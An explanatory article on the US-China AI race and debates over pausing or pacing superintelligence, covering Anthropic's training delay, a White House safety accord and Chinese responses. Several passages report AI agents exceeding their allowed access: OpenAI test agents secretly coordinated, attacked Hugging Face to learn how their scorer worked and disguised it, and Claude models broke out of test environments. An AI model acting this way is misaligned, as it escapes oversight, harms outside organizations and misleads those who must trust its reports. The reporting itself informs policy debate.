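# The US-China AI race and whether governments could pause or slow the development of superintelligence

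## The race to superintelligence and how slowing it became a government question

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, company heads and campaigners want governments to slow or stop that competition before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but many people in the industry expect it soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned in late 2026 that it was near. The signatories of an October 2025 statement believed that the leading companies could build it within a decade, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

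A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one requires compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. Much of it goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Developers keep buying more compute because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computing power are more capable, on a fairly predictable curve. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that over a decade of evidence supports these laws, and that if the trend continued for another year or two, it would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei has a stake in this forecast because he runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

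### Why AI that builds AI worries researchers

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems. The worry is a feedback loop in which a model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up work on its successor, and the successor, being a better researcher, speeds up the next round even more.

Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of AI takes twelve months and that each generation halves the time to the next. The following ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so all of them, however many there are, arrive within two years of the start. Safety testing and legislation would speed up much less, if at all.

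Keeping control depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment methods are imperfect, and developers find many failures only by studying a finished model. If developers build the next model before they understand the last one, those failures can carry over into a system that is already helping to design its own successor. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement.

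The halving is an assumption, though, and explosive progress depends on it. Chips take time to manufacture and large training runs take time to finish, however clever the researcher. If these delays become the limiting factor, each round gains less than the one before, and progress ends up fast but not explosive.

Some evidence that the loop has started comes from Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier but now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. By September he went further, reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This is an insider's description, not a measurement, and writing code is only one part of research.

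### Why people call it a race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of unencumbered AI firms competing openly for market share and investors' cash. Karpf points out that one of them, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei estimates, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone for half a year could therefore lose its place without doing much to delay superintelligence.

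The US administration says on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that America is in a race and intends to win it. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

The rivalry between companies and the rivalry between countries reinforce each other. Amodei argues for building AI partly because he fears that authoritarian powers would otherwise be the only ones to have it, and a government that restrained its own companies would face the same fear. Companies also cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei writes that some of the necessary coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

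Calling the competition a race implies that there is a prize and that the winner gets to keep it. People who think nobody could control a superintelligence reject that assumption, because they think a country would gain nothing by getting there first.

### Halt, pause, slowdown and pacing

Slowdown is the general term for any arrangement under which AI capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. A halt stops the work that makes the most capable models stronger, with no fixed end date. A pause stops that work for an agreed period, after which development resumes. Pacing means training continues at a rate meant to let safety work keep up.

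People often confuse a pause with a halt. The Quebec research institute Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, describes the 2023 letter as a request to "halt" training for at least six months, which is a pause. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) uses "halt" in the headline but makes the opposite mistake in the text, which says "pause". The statement it covers called for a prohibition with conditions for lifting it but no end date, and one signatory explained in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

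Anthropic's decision in November 2026 caused the same confusion. StanislavKrym's title says pretraining was "paused", but the company had delayed the start of one training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not affect models already on sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

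The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the difference between pacing and halting AI development with a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes slowing to 50, while Häggström wants the car stopped. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. The driver in the analogy cannot see the edge, but supporters of pacing think careful testing lets a developer see some way ahead, which would make slowing down worthwhile.

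### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

American official usage can also confuse readers, because federal agencies must now call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. President Donald Trump signed an executive order making the change on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had tried the name out at the United Nations and then put it to a vote on his social media account, where it beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

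The order changed the name from AI to SI but kept the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set, so a spam filter would qualify. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, but Giella, writing just after the deadline, still gave the statutory one.

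An official "SI" agreement or program therefore need not concern superintelligence. The Presidential SI Challenge, for example, is a competition for schoolchildren. The dialogue reported in Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) was about AI in general. On the day of the renaming, Trump also announced a voluntary pact with the heads of the largest AI companies. TechSpot's "Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers" (2026) describes a pact with internal controls and outside auditors, no penalty for breaking it, and no mention of a limit on how capable a model may become.

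Spelling helps a little in telling the terms apart, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and Trump's term is two capitalized words. Journalists and officials do not follow this reliably, and Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the same State Department page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence, which would give the abbreviation a second meaning in Washington.

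### From an open letter to two summits

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months.
- October 2025: The same institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which by the count in the AI Safety Newsletter drew over 50,000 signatories.
- July 2026: Researchers published Plan A, a proposal for a verified US-China slowdown lasting a decade.
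- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 2026: Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- September 2026: Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026).
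- 30 November 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, a step that Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI had written that labs might at some point need independent review and a limit on the growth of compute, and the signatories argued that this point had come. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) observed at the time. They called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the companies refused. The companies kept training, and no moratorium followed. Amodei thought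 then that a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 changed that calculation for him and for others. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant each agent to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, although they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The figures are estimates because the three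 investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Nobody was harmed, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but the agents' behavior alarmed people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected something far milder. Six months earlier, the typical public case of an AI system cheating on a test involved a single agent tampering with the test or looking up answers. In this attack, agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and they worked hard to disguise what they had done. Cotra and Amodei both extrapolate from this one event. Cotra expects that within about six months frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could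 take over much of the internet's machinery, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some readers of Cotra's post had a simpler explanation for the July incident, which was that OpenAI took poor precautions and should have cut the test machines off from the internet. They may well be right, but Amodei writes that milder incidents of the same sort have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Cotra argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and may have the same motives. She wants rules enforced "uniformly and fairly" on every developer, which no single company can provide.

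Amodei's essay came out in September, about two weeks after METR's report. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Karpf welcomed the talk of a slowdown but objected to who was proposing it, asking why the AI industry should get to police itself. At the start of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

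## The US government's position: stay ahead of China and keep guardrails light

The US government wants American companies to keep building more capable AI and lets them judge how fast they can safely go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who discussed AI safety with a Chinese vice premier before Xi's September visit, calls this "safe acceleration" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

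### The case for staying ahead

The administration gave its reasons in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In the introduction, Michael Kratsios and two other senior officials describe a race for "global dominance" that America must win, as it won the space race. They expect AI to bring new medicines and materials as well as military strength. They also want allied countries to build on American chips, models and applications, which would make the lead harder to lose. The space race is an odd precedent, though, because reaching the Moon first brought the United States prestige but no lasting control of space.

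In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, he told an audience that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

That is a much bigger claim than the one in the plan, since a country can come second in an important technology and still do well. It makes most sense if recursive self-improvement turns out to be fast, because a lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it. But fast self-improvement also makes researchers fear losing control of AI, so anyone who expects AI to settle the contest permanently has some reason to worry that it would harm the winner too.

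The administration argues that heavy regulation would deprive Americans of AI's benefits and leave most of the danger in place, because American limits would not stop Chinese developers. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising technology. Bessent told Axios that many Chinese models are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, lack guardrails and can be used anywhere in the world.

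Being ahead also gives the government some warning of new risks. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The government can study those risks and prepare defenses. If China led, Americans might first learn of a new capability when it was used to attack them.

The plan contains some guardrails. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also calls for research into how models work, because even specialists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. The administration says unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. It therefore treats safety research largely as a way to get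 more use out of AI, and does not suggest that development should wait for the results.

US policy on open models, which anyone can download and modify, fits awkwardly with the rest of the government's position. Bessent told Congress in mid-September that the United States needs more of them to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The argument for them is that American open models could become the world's standard. But users can strip the safeguards from American open models too, so powerful AI without guardrails could still spread everywhere, which was Bessent's complaint about Chinese models.

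### Johnson, Bessent and Sacks on slowing down

In September 2026 the administration and its allies in Congress had to respond to warnings from people inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Amodei then published an essay on pacing, and some members of Congress wanted to act.

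Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, faced calls to cancel a recess and pass a law. He said on 13 September that he would bring members back "if we had a solution", but that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and knew more about the technology than Congress did. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) also quotes him warning against "some sort of emergency moratorium".

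Two days later, Johnson told reporters more bluntly that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, with "serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but he wanted independent auditors and transparency from developers.

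In the same remarks, Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is hard to reconcile with his warning. If all the leading American companies chose to slow down, China would gain about as much ground as it would under a moratorium of the same length. One could argue that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown quickly, while a legal ban might outlast its purpose, but Johnson did not. He seems to object mainly to the government ordering a slowdown.

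David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI and signed the Action Plan, similarly said on the night Amodei's essay appeared that the major labs should pace themselves, without government intervention. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the idea that companies must trade speed for safety. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House later that month. Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

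*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who see both sides of Washington's argument with the AI companies as trying to preserve American dominance. They have a point about the shared goal, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. But the two sides still disagree about whether the government should ever be able to make a company slow down.

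### Trump's statements in September 2026

Trump at first denied that there was a problem. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, comparing it to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

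Around the same time, Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Such a guardrail depends on one person's judgment and lasts only until the next election.

On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with the AI companies. The same day, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In about two weeks he had moved from rejecting guardrails to agreeing to voluntary ones, but he still wanted the companies to police themselves.

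The president signed the accord without having to take back what he had said about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the accord's purpose was to assure Americans that the companies' technology was trustworthy, TechSpot reports, and a president who thinks the fears are a hoax could also want that.

Johnson and Bessent's argument about China still allows for guardrails if China accepts the same limits, because the United States would not necessarily lose its lead. Whether China would accept them is a matter for the talks between the two governments.

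### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document is two pages long, and one page is signatures. Some reports call it by its own title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

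Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
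3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

These quotations come from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

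Large banks have similar layers of control, but they also answer to regulators who can fine them or close them down. The accord has no such regulator. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

TechSpot points out that the companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord includes the independent auditors Johnson had asked for two weeks earlier, but much less transparency than Johnson wanted. Unless the findings are published, outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding an audit was.

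The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not whether it should train its next model, so a developer could pass every audit while doubling its compute every few months. If an auditor found that the controls could no longer keep up with the models, the company would have to fix the problem, but the four layers do not require it to stop training in the meantime.

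The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it "may eventually make sense" to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration was considering this. But Trump has pushed back on calls for new safety rules, as Mascellino notes, so a strict law seems unlikely under this administration. A law that only required audits might still be light enough to pass, and Johnson has said he favors independent auditors.

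Basu describes Sacks treating the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Yet even Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, spoke of winning, saying at the White House that with the right approach "we can win safely".

### Can the companies police themselves?

Trump praised the accord for its "tremendous self-policing". Critics object to this because the executives who would have to delay a product also profit from releasing it. They stand to lose more money from a delay the more the market rewards whoever comes first. On the day of the signing, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

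OpenAI provided an example the same day. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before OpenAI models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If that account is right, staff saw the trouble coming and managers failed to act on their warnings. An independent board committee might have fixed this, though more monitoring would not have, but only if its directors were willing to overrule management while competitors continued development.

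The administration replies that self-policing rightly leaves the blame with the labs. Bessent said on 21 September that the attack on Hugging Face was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the government would not give the labs a "liability shield". He argued that the companies were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability. Pringle quotes him as saying that this would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

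Bessent's worry is reasonable if officials approve each new model. A company could point to the approval when something went wrong, so it would have less reason to be careful. But according to Pringle's summary, Amodei used his essay to ask for government help in coordinating companies and making safety standards legally binding. Binding standards would add to the companies' duties, and Congress could pass them without reducing anyone's liability.

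Liability also works best for ordinary accidents, where the victims can sue and the company can pay. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent extinction, the outcome Coxon and Hubinger fear most, because nobody would be left to sue.

Bessent also says the labs "can slow down any time they want to". When Axios asked him in October about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Each company can do so individually, but the accord does nothing to keep a company that slows down alone from falling behind its competitors.

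The government's reviews of new models are voluntary, but Bessent said the administration reserves the right to intervene if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns. He named no threshold in the remarks that Brown reports, so a company would have to guess how much danger the administration will tolerate.

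## China's position: development first, with regulation and no slowdown

Johnson and Bessent oppose a slowdown partly because they assume that China would not join one. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) lays out the reasoning that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't. Chinese officials and experts have rejected the slowdown that American executives proposed. Some of their reasons would apply to any limit on AI, but others would apply only to a limit that kept the United States ahead.

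### Beijing's reply to Amodei

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also asked Washington to keep China from getting powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and said democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). In the remarks that state media carried, he did not say whether AI was advancing too fast.

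The commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But Trump was dismissing the fears behind the post as a hoax.

A Global Times editorial called the Anthropic CEO's essay disguised containment and a Cold War playbook for AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing finds it ironic that Washington demands cooperation while limiting China's access to compute.

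The complaint is reasonable, because if China accepted Amodei's plan as written, it would slow down from second place, with fewer chips, under an arrangement designed to keep it second. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. His own terms give China little reason to do so. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

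Chinese analysts also doubt that the American companies are sincere. "No company will actually slow down," the industry analyst Ma Jihua told Qi's newspaper. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay came out the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The company had also promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down. Zhang Xiaorong, head of a Beijing technology research institute, thinks the leading companies want to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University adds that smaller companies would struggle to pay for stricter tests and audits. Trump's adviser Sacks made a similar accusation of "regulatory capture".

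Ma's prediction soon looked too strong. In November Anthropic delayed its next model, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". Ma could still reply that six weeks is a short delay for a company with ten-year computing contracts. But a company that profits from a rule can still be right about the danger. The main outside evidence for that danger is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR does not sell AI models.

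China had rejected Amodei's terms but was willing to discuss AI with the United States. On 28 September, after the two presidents had met, Guo called the planned AI talks between the two countries an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Chinese experts on slowing down

Some Chinese experts object to more than Amodei's terms. On 2 December, two days after he announced Anthropic's delay, several of them discussed frontier AI at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) relays the quote from the South China Morning Post.

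Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the same newspaper report. An AI system that redesigns its successor might well do both, so Gao's rule could cover the work Amodei fears most.

But regulators would have to recognize such a system in time. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the panel, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, which the company had not expected.

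Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide how fast AI develops, rather than a few company heads. He proposed regulating AI safety like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. A regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, so this would mean tougher rules than the United States has now. Market forces are a stranger choice for setting the pace, since they put any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

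In September, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a different reason for going faster. He said American developers, with their enormous computing power, may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot, so Chinese companies might need to "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". Huawei makes AI chips and would gain from such a push. But *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) also cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks people at American labs may indeed see more dangerous things.

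By Xu's reasoning, China would consider slowing down only once its models were as worrying as the American ones. But developers can learn from a dangerous model without building one themselves, and anyone can read METR's report. If Chinese developers are unconvinced because they lack evidence, American companies could try to persuade them by sharing more.

### The dangers Chinese leaders name

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI's risks the day after Amodei's came out. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six principal risks. Going by China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), they are roughly these:

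- Political security: Hostile groups can use AI to spread rumors and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale.
- Cyberattacks: AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software.
- Espionage and data leaks: Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather secrets, and some Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- Technology restrictions: Some countries limit access to advanced equipment in the name of national security.
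- Weak governance: AI is developing faster than laws and ethical standards.
- War: Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective strikes are.

Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Most of the dangers the essay lists come from people misusing AI, and a slowdown would be poorly suited to addressing several of them. The minister wants stronger security reviews, a platform that monitors risks and gives early warnings, and faster lawmaking. He also wants more research on chips and software, because he counts foreign technology restrictions among the threats. Slowing down would leave China more exposed to those restrictions.

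Xi went further in July, in a speech that China Daily published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). He said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

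Arcesati is not sure that Xi means by "control" what Western safety researchers mean, because in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still sees a modest shift. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, but have paid more attention to it as the models approached the frontier. This fits Xu's claim that the risks become visible only up close.

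Some Chinese scientists have been more explicit. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in signing a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. One of the statement's red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This would rule out fully automatic self-improvement but allow ordinary AI development to continue.

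It is hard to know how much influence these scientists have on policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that their main effect has been on public opinion in China, where they are among the most authoritative voices on AI.

### Rules at home and proposals abroad

China regulates the release of AI models more tightly than the United States does. Developers must pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, but the rules do not cover later changes to it, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

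The reviews do much less to control what happens inside a lab. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a lab could train a very dangerous model and use it for its own research without a review under those measures. Chen Yixin has called for laws that also cover research and development, which could close this gap.

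Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told Asia Society's researchers that American chip restrictions can make safety worse. The likely reason, according to Hajdari, is that many labs lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. But labs with more chips might use them for capability too.

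There are signs that the rules will get stricter. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish. Beijing has drafted export controls on some AI technology. In 2025, Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its founding a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but warns that the association faces substantial obstacles at home.

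China has proposed international rules that promote both AI development and safety. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls on countries to test AI for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also calls on them to build computing infrastructure faster and encourage "bold attempts". It sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

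On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi announced its founding in Shanghai a year later, with 29 member countries that include Russia and Pakistan but neither the United States nor any major Western democracy. Schaefer calls it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. The organization could not run a slowdown without the United States, since most of the companies that would need to slow down are American. China has still taken part in Western efforts, signing the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, in 2023.

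### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The national strategy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, as Cowhig explains in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen Yixin likewise calls for an "application-oriented approach" in an essay that Cowhig translates. *WSJ: China's AI Bet Practical* (Newsmax, 2025) summarizes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Xi and other leaders had largely sidestepped the excitement about human-level AI and were urging companies to build efficient tools they could sell quickly.

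This approach also rests on a theory of how countries gain power. Jeffrey Ding, who has studied more than ten technologies with wide uses, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that such technologies take decades to change economies and armies. Electricity, for example, transformed militaries mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows this pattern, a country gains more from using it widely than from inventing the best model. Ding concedes that AI could be different, especially if recursive self-improvement speeds everything up.

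Others see signs that China is racing for the frontier. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 and to win a "first mover advantage". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* interprets this as an ever-widening lead, based on the expectation that AI will help produce better versions of itself. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* describes a conviction in Beijing that falling behind in AI would help the United States cut short China's rise. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that China's leading AI companies want to overtake the Americans, whatever it takes.

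The case for practical aims is stronger as a description of government policy, because it is based on recent official documents. CSET's argument relies on its own reading of one phrase in a 2017 plan, and Lin's evidence is about companies. Fear of falling behind also explains why a government would want to keep up, a more modest goal than reaching superintelligence first. But a secret project would probably not appear in published plans. And China could get close to superintelligence without setting out to, because a model good enough to design products and write software can also do AI research.

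If China's leaders mainly want useful AI, a cap on the largest training runs would interfere fairly little with their goals, as long as Chinese companies could keep improving and selling their products. The United States could also slow down somewhat with less fear that China would rush to gain a decisive lead. But a government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little reason to accept limits to protect against it, so it would want something else in return. Asia Society's researchers heard that the most requested goodwill gesture was removing Chinese companies from US trade blacklists.

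If China's leaders do want superintelligence, a cap would stop them from getting it. They might still accept one if they expected to lose the race or believed that nobody could control superintelligence. Both governments would then have strong reasons to cheat, so the deal would need close verification.

China would probably resist a freeze on AI capabilities at today's levels. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen Qingrui that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", and a freeze while the Americans lead would do that. Beijing would more easily accept a ceiling somewhat above the best models of both countries, because Chinese companies could catch up before it applied to them. But that ceiling would also permit some of the progress that supporters of a halt want to prevent.

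## Slow the pace and require proof of safety, without stopping

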